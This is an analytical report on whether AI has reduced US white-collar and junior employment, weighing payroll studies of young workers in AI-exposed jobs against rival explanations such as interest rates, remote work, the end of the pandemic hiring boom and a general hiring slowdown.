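The largest recent estimate of lost employment comes from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and the group RAISE US. In November 2026, they calculated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers think the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

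The result depends heavily on the trend. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the expected total and built up over almost seven years from 2019. If the trend in white-collar employment growth had been 0.7 percentage points a year lower over that period, for any reason, there would be no shortfall. The years from 2005 to 2019 also include a deep recession and a long recovery, so the slope of the trend depends on which start and end years are used.

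A shrinking labour force is a good reason to expect slower job growth. The US labour force grew by about a million people a year between 2005 and 2019, but it shrank by a million over the past year, leaving it about two million short of its old path. White-collar jobs are about a fifth of the total, so a proportional share of that shortfall would explain about 400,000 of the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs. It would explain fewer if weak hiring drove people out of the labour force.

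Crane and Soto found that the industries growing fastest before the pandemic generally grew more slowly from 2020 to mid-2025. After they accounted for this slowdown, employment in industries with many coders exactly matched what their earlier growth would predict. Had they assumed that the old growth rates would continue, employment in those industries would have looked lower than expected.

Pandemic over-hiring alone probably does not explain why employment is 1.5 million jobs below its old trend. If firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, correcting the mistake should only bring employment back to that trend. Something else must have slowed white-collar hiring, or the old trend no longer applies.

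Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, or roughly 2%, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Measuring from so soon after the hiring boom exaggerates the fall, and some of the growth elsewhere is in health care, which an ageing population needs in any case. Still, office employment rarely shrinks for more than three years while other employment grows. AI may well be part of the explanation, but the 1.5 million figure measures the whole gap between white-collar employment and its old trend, whatever the cause.

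### What has happened to pay

So far there is little sign that the pay of workers exposed to AI has suffered, as one would expect if employers wanted fewer of them. In the November 2025 version of their payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages around 2022. A large Danish study cited by SIEPR found that workers' use of AI had changed their tasks but not yet their hours or earnings.

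Stable pay could mean that demand for exposed workers has hardly changed and that junior employment fell for some other reason. It could also mean that demand has fallen but pay has not yet adjusted. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, and leaving a vacancy open saves more money and causes less resentment, so pay might change only after several years of weak hiring.

Average wages can also rise because firms employ fewer junior workers. Suppose a firm has six senior programmers who earn $150,000 each and four juniors who earn $80,000 each. Their average pay is $122,000. If two juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises to $132,500, although nobody got a raise and the firm wants fewer programmers. Crane and Soto warn that changes of this kind may be larger than any effect of AI on wages. A convincing test would follow the same workers over time or compare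 the pay offered for identical jobs.

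## Young workers in exposed jobs: the payroll evidence

The government's household survey reaches only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month, and its estimates of their number often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used payroll records from ADP for *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which they released in August 2025 and revised a year later with data to June 2026.

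Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision.

### The sample

ADP runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million people in the US. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, at a fixed set of firms with pay records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026. It leaves out part-time staff and anyone aged 70 or over. To study the years before ChatGPT, the researchers use a smaller set of firms with records since January 2018.

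Using a fixed set of firms prevents a company's switch to another payroll provider from being counted as job losses. But it also limits the sample to firms that survived, whose employment rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US payrolls. The sample overrepresents large firms and manufacturers, and includes very few firms with under ten employees. The pattern among young workers looks similar when firms can enter and leave the sample.

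Job titles are missing for roughly 30% of the workers. Where possible, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a title the same person held earlier or later. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12% with the added titles and by 8% without them.

The researchers rank occupations by the β score, using GPT-4's ratings, and divide the occupations, not the workers, into fifths. Accountants, customer service representatives and software developers are in the most exposed fifth, and cleaners and plumbers are in the least exposed. In November 2022, about 57% of the sample's 22-to-25-year-olds worked in the two most exposed fifths. The figure in the household survey is only about 35%, so young workers at the sampled firms are more likely to be in exposed jobs than young workers overall.

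### How the 19% is computed

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, they would have reached 1.10 times their starting level. They stood at 0.89 times that level:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed jobs fell by 11%. The rest of the 19% shortfall is growth that they missed.

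The shortfall is also larger than the net loss of jobs for young people. In a group of 1,000 young workers split as in the sample, 570 would start in exposed jobs and 430 in other jobs. By June 2026, about 507 would be in exposed jobs and 473 in others, or 980 in all. If exposed jobs had grown by 10%, as the others did, there would be 627 of them. The headline measure therefore gives a shortfall of 120 jobs, although total employment fell by only 20. Some of the people who did not get an exposed job presumably took one of the 43 extra jobs elsewhere. Each of them widened the gap twice, by lowering employment in exposed jobs and raising it in other jobs.

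Still, other work did not fully make up for the loss. Employment fell by 1.9% among 22-to-25-year-olds, while it rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by 11% among people aged 35 to 40.

### Who is affected, and how

The same records show no economy-wide job loss. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, a little slower than average. Among workers aged 35 to 49, it grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths, so experienced workers did well in the same occupations where beginners did badly. In the November 2025 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost 20% from its peak in late 2022. Among home health aides, who do work that AI can hardly do, employment has grown most in the youngest group.

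The gap is still growing; the same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15%. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month of contraction in a row. The fall had been 4.3% in June, but one month of slower decline is not a recovery. Employment of 26-to-30-year-olds in these jobs fell by 2.1%, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees faint signs of a similar pattern up to age 34.

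Young women have fared worse than young men, mainly because they do different jobs. About 44% of early-career women in the sample work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of men. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in those jobs has fallen by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% for young men. But women's employment also grew more slowly in the least exposed jobs, so the gap in annual employment growth between the most and least exposed jobs is nearly the same for both sexes, at 5.8 percentage points for women and 5.2 for men.

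The decline comes from reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate hiring and separation rates by dividing the number of people who joined a firm over a year, and the number who left, by employment at the start of the year. Both rates have fallen for all age groups since 2022. For young workers in the most exposed jobs, the separation rate has fallen at least as much as in the least exposed jobs, but the hiring rate has dropped further.

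Reduced hiring shrinks a young age group faster than a whole workforce, because people also leave the group by getting older. Suppose a bank has 100 graduate trainees aged 22 to 25. Each year 25 of them turn 26, and the bank hires 25 new graduates to replace them. If it starts hiring only 20 a year and dismisses nobody, it will have 80 trainees in that age group after four years.

This arithmetic also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people usually enter them at 22 or later, while a warehouse may have hired many of its 22-year-olds at 19. A general hiring slowdown would then reduce the number of young bank trainees faster than the number of young warehouse workers. The researchers reply that they find a similar gap in occupations that need no degree, and among people aged 18 to 21.

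Pay has changed little. Average pay can mislead when a firm stops hiring beginners, so the researchers also looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new recruits. Among those who stayed, base pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, for older workers as well as young ones. Starting pay for young recruits is not clearly related to exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so employers may have cut pay in ways these records miss.

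### Automation and augmentation

If AI is responsible, junior employment should fall most in occupations where people hand tasks over to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with Claude as automation or augmentation. For each occupation, they measured how much people used Claude for its tasks overall, the share of related conversations that were automation, and the share that were augmentation. They included all three measures in one regression.

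Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose automation share was one standard deviation higher. The difference was below 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and below 1 point for people over 50. Augmentation had no clear association with employment growth for the youngest workers, and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. With later releases of the Index, the difference for the youngest group is about 8 points, so the result doesn't depend on one month's conversations.

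The researchers consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting employment. Higher interest rates, for example, would not obviously lead employers to avoid beginners specifically in jobs whose tasks people delegate to Claude.

But the main measure comes from conversations recorded around the start of 2025, after much of the decline had happened. It describes the kind of work an occupation involves, not what employers were doing with AI in 2023. Work that a person can hand to Claude with one instruction may also be easy to send abroad or to automate with older software. Outsourcing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the gap also appears in occupations that people generally cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

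The decline is also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but those states may differ from the others in many ways, including how many technology firms they have. ADP hides the identity of its clients, so the researchers could not compare firms that use AI with firms that do not.

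### What happens when other causes are taken into account

To compare AI with other possible causes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how much employment of young workers changed in each of about 600 occupations, giving more weight to larger ones. They then estimated the gap between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed, holding their other features constant. The figures below come from the firms with records since 2018.

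| Features held constant | Gap for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on the years before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

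A slump confined to the technology industry does not explain the gap either. In the main sample, the gap without controls is 19.3 points. Excluding computer occupations narrows it to 19.0 points, and excluding technology firms narrows it to 16.6.

Holding the share of graduates constant halves the gap and leaves it only weakly significant. With all three features held constant, the gap is no longer statistically significant. It could still exist, though, because the standard error in the last row implies a plausible range from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise, which includes both the original estimate and no effect.

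### Education as a rival cause or as AI's route

AI exposure is hard to separate from education. Graduates make up at most 35% of workers in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, so comparing the most and least exposed jobs largely means comparing graduate jobs with other jobs.

Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates. For instance, the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties, and employers may find them less well prepared. In that case, 9 points is the better estimate because it holds education constant.

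But AI may affect young people through their education, because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Suppose AI had reduced young employment by 20% in every graduate job and had no effect on other jobs. A regression that included both AI exposure and the share of graduates would attribute the entire decline to education and none to AI. If AI does work through education, holding education constant removes part of its effect, and the true figure is closer to 18 points. The researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

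In the payroll data, among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. A problem specific to graduates cannot explain that pattern. Among occupations where more than 70% have a degree, young people's employment fell by similar amounts in more and less exposed jobs. These similar declines count against AI as the explanation, but not decisively, because none of these occupations is in the least exposed fifth, so they differ less in exposure.

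### The decline before ChatGPT

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was already falling relative to the least exposed jobs before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. During the pandemic, employment in the most exposed jobs held up far better than in the least exposed, which include hotel cleaning and kitchen work. By mid-2020, the most exposed fifth had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed compared with 2018 and 2019. That gain had roughly disappeared by November 2022, and the most exposed fifth has since fallen about 17 points below its relative level in 2018 and 2019.

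Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs had been only a return to normal, it would have stopped at the earlier level. The decline continued for more than three years, even after interest rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

This is a reasonable argument, but the speed of the decline does little to support it. The first 13 points of the decline took just under two and a half years, about 5.4 points a year, and the next 17 took just over three and a half years, about 4.7 points a year. On average, the decline was no faster after ChatGPT's release than before it. If AI explains the second part, it became the cause just as the recovery from the pandemic ended. That is possible, since the recovery had to end at some point, but one long-running cause could have produced the same path.

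The researchers' February 2026 update dated the significant decline only from 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now thinks that causes other than AI probably drove the earlier falls. The 19% shortfall is measured from November 2022, so it includes those falls.

### What changed between the versions

The headline figures from the three main versions look like a steady increase, but the researchers changed how they calculate them.

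| Version | Data to | Headline decline | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | All young workers in the sample, by exposure |

The earlier method removes anything that affects a whole firm equally. If a retailer has a bad year and hires fewer programmers and fewer shelf-stackers, the difference between the two groups stays the same. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. That measure rose from 15% to 19% over the year.

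The within-firm estimates have become less certain. With data to June 2026, they show a decline of about 7% for the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11% for the next fifth, relative to the least exposed. When the researchers applied their August 2025 rules for selecting firms to the new data, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from about 12% to 5% and was no longer statistically significant, while the estimate for the next fifth rose slightly. The researchers had also improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles, and the within-firm comparison was sensitive to such changes. The low estimates suggest that much of the simple gap arises because young people in exposed jobs tend to work at firms that have grown more slowly.

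In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before language models became common. They revised this in the 2026 version, acknowledging that the two groups were already diverging, particularly around the pandemic.

### The weaker pattern in national surveys

The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, can be used to check whether ADP's clients are typical. In the survey, young people's employment grew by 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in ADP's records over the same period was 13.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the payroll sample, hardly changed the result.

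The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP payroll records. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew 25 points more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed in the survey, but 7 points less in the ADP records. These industries employ about 24% of young workers in the survey and only 16% in the ADP records.

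Part of the discrepancy may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau revised its population estimates for 2024. But counting respondents without the Bureau's weights widened the survey's gap only to 4.7 points. The payroll figures therefore look more reliable for office-based industries than for young Americans in general.

Hiring may also have moved to firms outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that new businesses have been forming much faster than before the pandemic, and that few of them are in the sample. But they also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI tend to have smaller and more senior staffs, so these firms, at least, are unlikely to have hired many of the beginners missing from the payroll data.

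## Other explanations for the fall in junior hiring

Economists have proposed four causes other than AI for the decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs: higher interest rates, remote work, the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and a general slowdown in hiring. All four predate most firms' use of AI and affected many of the same office jobs, so much of the debate is about the order of events.

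| Period | Interest rates | AI | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Near zero | No mass-market chatbot | Technology firms hire heavily |
| January to October 2022 | Rise from March | GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, goes on general release in June | Postings for exposed jobs peak in March and April, then fall |
| November 2022 to summer 2023 | Reach their peak | ChatGPT in November; a way to build it into other software in March | Exposed industries hire fewer 22-to-24-year-olds |
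| Late 2023 and 2024 | Hold steady, then start to fall | ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023; reasoning models in 2024 | Young workers in exposed jobs fall behind others at the same firm |
| 2025 | Fall further | Claude Code in February | Exposed industries' hiring rate for young people largely recovers, but they employ fewer of them |
| First half of 2026 | Below their peak | GPT-5.4 in March | The payroll gap reaches 19% |

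### Higher interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and give firms less reason to expand. If higher rates caused the fall in junior hiring, the fall should have begun when rates rose and should reverse as rates come down, however good AI becomes.

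The best-known case for this explanation is *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), by Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google. The paper uses data on 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard these industries as especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

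They also doubt that firms could have replaced junior staff with AI so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment of young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI offered companies a version of ChatGPT with privacy and security assurances. This timing is a strong argument that AI did not cause the early decline, but it does not show that interest rates did.

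Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, find a similar date using different records. They used monthly claims for unemployment benefits to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupation groups. People in occupations exposed to AI normally have a much lower risk than others. From early 2022 their advantage shrank, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. The risk in the most exposed groups rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off.

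The decline in this advantage closely tracks the Fed's interest rate. Frank and colleagues estimate a large effect on exposed workers in the months after ChatGPT's release, but it is no longer significant once they control for this relationship. However, their data contain only one steep rise in rates, and anything else that changed in 2022 and stayed changed would follow a similar path. They say they cannot separate the effect of interest rates from the effects of remote work, a correction after the hiring boom, or the tax change that made software development more expensive.

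Other studies of job postings disagree. Frank and colleagues report that *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, also dates the relative decline in US postings to before ChatGPT. Sweden's central bank raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Researchers writing in ProMarket used that gap to test whether higher rates or ChatGPT explained the decline there. They studied every advertisement on the public employment service's site and found little evidence that ChatGPT was the cause. But the Dallas Fed found that openings in Texas fell after ChatGPT's release in occupations whose tasks AI can automate, and that established firms shifted their job advertising away from exposed occupations.

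A more direct test is whether exposed jobs react strongly to interest rates in general. Both sides cite a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and two colleagues. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite it as evidence that rate rises hit easily automated work hardest. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used its estimates to control for interest rates, and the payroll gap barely changed. As they acknowledge in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the estimates do not distinguish young workers from older ones, so they cannot show how rate rises affected beginners.

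*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, tests this with government records that link workers to their employers and do not depend on which firms are ADP's clients. It ranks each combination of industry and state by exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, hires of 22-to-24-year-olds dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and their employment fell 12% over the next ten quarters, while it held steady in less exposed industries.

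Industries with high exposure to AI did not react unusually strongly to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Tucker estimates that such changes could account for up to a quarter of the 12-percentage-point relative decline, which would make interest rates a contributing cause at most. However, the exposure rankings cover whole industries, so a bank's receptionists and cleaners count as equally exposed.

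None of the proposed causes easily explains the sudden drop in hires. Interest rates had already been rising for eight months, and hardly any firms were using ChatGPT in production by early 2023. An experiment that Frank and colleagues cite gives little support to the idea that employers stopped hiring in anticipation of AI. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do came to expect more automation but did not change their hiring plans.

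The Stanford group's main reply to the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single cut in yearly hiring keeps reducing the number of workers in an age group for years. If a bank with 100 trainees aged 22 to 25 reduces its yearly intake from 25 to 20, its hiring rate falls from 25% of trainees to 20% in the first year. After four years it has only 80 trainees, so the hiring rate is back to 25% even though the bank still recruits only 20 people a year.

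Tucker found this pattern in exposed industries, where the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025 because there were fewer young employees. A cut in hiring in 2022 could therefore have kept reducing young employment until 2026. Its effect should have ended by then, so if the gap is still widening in 2027, something must have reduced hiring again.

### Remote work

Remote work might make employers prefer experienced staff, because beginners need more supervision and learn less when their colleagues are elsewhere. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, express this in a model in which a firm hires juniors partly for their current work and partly because some will become seniors. In slightly simplified notation, the value of a junior to the firm is

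(s + p × V) / (r + p + q)

Here s is the yearly surplus from the junior's work after paying the wage and the cost of supervision, p and q are the shares of juniors who become seniors and who leave each year, V is the value of a senior to the firm, and r is the interest rate.

Suppose a junior produces work worth $90,000 a year, earns $55,000 and needs supervision that costs $25,000 in senior time, leaving the firm a surplus of $10,000. Each year, 25% of juniors become seniors, who are each worth $100,000 to the firm, and 15% leave. At an interest rate of 5%, the junior is worth about $78,000. If working from home raises the cost of supervision to $30,000 and lowers the promotion rate to 20%, the junior's value falls to $62,500. Firms in the model hire in proportion to value, so if juniors and seniors are equally costly to recruit, the junior share of new hires falls from 44% to 38%.

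If remote work explains the fall, employers should also hire fewer beginners in remote jobs that AI does badly, such as family therapy, and hire more of them when teams return to the office. This is hard to test because remote work and AI affect much the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler measured remote work by the share of an occupation's postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day at home. Their ranking of 683 occupations has a correlation of 0.77 with the ranking by AI exposure. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

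Lambert and Schindler then compared 243 million hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025, using data mostly from LinkedIn profiles. The table shows how much the junior share of hires fell after 2022 for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

| Measure | Considered alone | Both considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | 1.69 points | 1.42 points |
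| AI exposure | 1.34 points | 0.41 points |

AI exposure and remote work each look important alone, but most of AI's apparent effect disappears when the comparison includes both. Lambert and Schindler illustrate the size of the shift by comparing financial analysts with construction carpenters. Relative to carpenters, about one in 20 new analyst hires had shifted from a junior to a more senior person by 2025.

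One objection is that the remote-work score is the better measure, since it records what employers offered, while the AI score estimates what a language model could do. When two causes overlap this much, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that is measured better. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI score and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. But some of the score's errors are systematic, since receptionists and bank tellers use AI far less than their scores imply.

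Lambert and Schindler also compared employers with similar exposure to both remote work and AI. Those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted away from junior staff by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more than those that had not. Lambert and Schindler could not make the same comparison for AI because they had no equally broad measure of which employers had adopted it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on ADP's records. AI exposure still predicted a decline in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. They defined juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a seniority label based on job title and work history. A 40-year-old in a first programming job could be junior by that label but not by age. It is unclear whether the different definitions explain the different results.

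The most direct evidence that remote work reduces junior hiring comes from one Fortune 500 company's hiring records, described in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026). When the company closed its offices in the pandemic, it hired fewer beginners and more experienced people. After the offices reopened, it went back to hiring younger staff for teams based in one place, but not for teams spread over several. Interest rates and AI were the same for both kinds of team, so neither readily explains the difference, though one company may not be typical.

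Unemployment among young graduates rose modestly, from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025. Emanuel and two co-authors estimate that remote work explains 64% of that rise, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. The Harvard economist David Deming also suspects remote work. He told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT's release.

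Data on graduates' careers suggest that the fall began even earlier. Frank and colleagues used more than ten million LinkedIn profiles to track the first jobs of successive graduating classes. The class of 2021 was less likely than earlier classes to start in jobs highly exposed to AI, even in its first months on the labour market. Interest rates were still near zero and technology firms were hiring heavily, so neither higher rates nor the end of the boom can explain that early shortfall. Remote work and the pandemic's disruption of students' education are both possible explanations. The shortfall also appeared in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests that the problem was not limited to work AI can do.

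### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Technology and business-services firms hired unusually many people in 2021 and may have hired fewer afterwards to correct for it. But in ADP's records, jobs exposed to AI had lost their pandemic gains by about November 2022 and then kept falling behind other jobs. A correction can therefore explain the decline before that date much better than the decline after it.

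Data on unemployment benefit claims only partly fit a return to normal after the pandemic. Frank and colleagues find that unemployment risk since ChatGPT's release has been about the same as before the pandemic, but the occupations exposed to AI have lost much of their usual advantage over others. A simple return to normal would have restored that advantage.

Firms that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 could still have needed fewer beginners in 2026 because they had enough staff with a few years' experience. If so, employment in exposed jobs should have held up among people in their late twenties. The payroll records give some evidence that it did not. At firms with records since 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among 26-to-30-year-olds grew about 5 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference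 was not statistically significant. At the wider set of firms with records since 2021, the gap was about 7 points and was significant. Both gaps were much smaller than those for the youngest workers.

### A general slowdown in hiring

US employers have been hiring and dismissing few people, which mainly hurts those who do not yet have a job. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes much of young graduates' difficulty in the job market to the low hiring rate. It also notes that only about one in ten workers with a degree is in a high-tech industry.

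A hiring freeze that applies to all ages can look like discrimination against the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls by 25%, while the other age groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Total employment falls by only about 2%.

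Experienced workers also change jobs less often in a weak market, so fewer of the posts below them open up. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that job finding and job switching have fallen more among workers with high exposure to AI and high adoption of it than among others. Either AI or a slowdown concentrated in office work could cause this.

If the slowdown is general, employers should have cut junior and senior hiring about equally. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that they did, at least in job advertisements. Since spring 2022, junior and senior postings in the occupations most exposed to AI have fallen roughly in parallel, and junior postings stabilised sooner. Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite LinkedIn figures from July 2025, when entry-level hiring was 23% below its pre-pandemic rate and all hiring was 18% below. On those figures,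 most of the fall in junior hiring is part of a wider decline.

Records of actual hires look very different. In the four countries that Lambert and Schindler studied, junior hires since 2023 have been 12% to 26% below their pre-pandemic average, while senior hires have been 5% to 21% above it. Employers may advertise a junior post and then give it to someone with experience, which is easier when many people are looking for work. The difference could also come from how the data companies classify junior jobs. If the hiring records are right, a general slowdown does not fully explain the fall in junior hiring, because employers have become more selective about whom they hire.

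A general slowdown also doesn't explain why young people's employment at ADP's clients grew by about 10% in jobs less exposed to AI. People are starting graduate jobs later, but that is unlikely to fully explain the fall in junior hiring, since the gap between more and less exposed jobs remains in work that needs no degree.

### Why graduate unemployment can stay flat

If fewer jobs exposed to AI are open to beginners, unemployment among recent graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu looked for this in the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, because a new class is looking for work, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They defined recent graduates as people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying, and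 compared them with older graduates and with young people without a degree.

The official unemployment rate for graduates showed no significant rise. It leaves out graduates who want a job but are not actively searching. Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. There was some sign that unemployment rose more in occupations suited to remote work.

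Fairlie and Wu's comparison of 2026 with the previous four years is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026, but it does not show that hiring in AI-exposed jobs has recovered, because much of the decline had already happened during those four years. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points from three years earlier. The household survey is also small. If a summer's three rounds contain about 3,300 interviews with recent graduates and 7% of them are unemployed, a change of one percentage point between two summers is within sampling error.

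Graduates can also take other work. Suppose that of 100 graduates in the labour force, 60 have jobs exposed to AI, 34 have other jobs and six are unemployed. If employers offer only 50 exposed jobs and ten graduates find work in shops, schools or hospitals instead, exposed employment falls by 17% but unemployment stays at 6%. The graduates may earn less and use less of what they studied, but the unemployment rate does not measure those losses.

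Some of these graduates may take jobs that would have gone to people without a degree. That would raise unemployment in one of Fairlie and Wu's comparison groups, so the comparison would understate the harm to young people as a whole. Others may return to university, which removes them from the count.

### What each cause could explain, and how to separate them

AI can explain almost none of the fall in employment in AI-exposed jobs before November 2022. The end of the pandemic boom fits that period best, and higher interest rates added to the fall from the spring of 2022. During 2023, remote work, the general slowdown and the delayed effects of the rate rises are all more plausible main causes than AI, which few firms had yet adopted.

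AI is a more plausible explanation for the fall in junior hiring from 2024 onwards, because more firms used it and the models were much better. Interest rates are a weaker explanation for those years, apart from the delayed effect of earlier cuts in hiring. Remote work remains a strong alternative explanation because it has persisted.

The size of remote work's contribution is the least certain. Controlling for remote work reduces the payroll gap between the most and least exposed occupations by about 15%, but it reduces AI's apparent effect on the junior share of hires by about 70% in Lambert and Schindler's data. These figures concern different outcomes, so remote work's true contribution need not lie between them. The causes may also reinforce each other. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so,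 some of remote work's apparent effect may be an effect of AI.

A recovery in hiring would help to distinguish these explanations. If interest rates or the general slowdown are holding beginners back, junior hiring should recover in exposed occupations along with hiring elsewhere. If AI is the cause, exposed occupations should lag, especially at firms that use it most. Researchers can test the effect of remote work by comparing teams that have been ordered back to the office with teams that haven't, as long as both do the same tasks with the same AI tools. For example, if a bank brings back one group of analysts and leaves another at home, only the first should start hiring more beginners if remote work is the cause.

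Frank and colleagues argue that resolving the dispute requires data linking workers to firms' actual use of AI, rather than exposure scores and ChatGPT's release date. To test the remote-work explanation too, the data would have to show where each team works. Researchers could then check whether junior hiring fell at firms that adopted AI but kept staff in the office, and whether it fell at remote firms that did not adopt AI.

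## Employment at firms that adopt AI

The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used do not show which employers have adopted AI. Other researchers have linked employment at individual firms to evidence of AI use, with mixed results. Most US executives see no effect on their staff numbers. Some small firms that spend heavily on AI have grown fast, while large firms that bought an AI coding assistant have hired fewer junior programmers.

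### What firms report

SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey say AI has affected their number of employees, with as many gains as losses. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity. Over 90% of firms in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported no change in headcount due to AI over the past three years, according to AI News (2026).

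The Census figures count every firm once, so a shop that hires one more assistant offsets an insurer that cuts 500 jobs. Total employment can therefore change even when equal numbers of firms report gains and losses. Executives may also overlook some losses, because a layoff is easier to notice than a vacancy that no manager asked to fill.

Executives expect somewhat more change in future. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reports that, on average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years and lower headcount by 1.2%. If they meant output per employee, these forecasts imply about 1% more output, so firms would use a little over half of the gain to employ fewer people. With normal staff turnover, most firms could reduce headcount by that much without layoffs.

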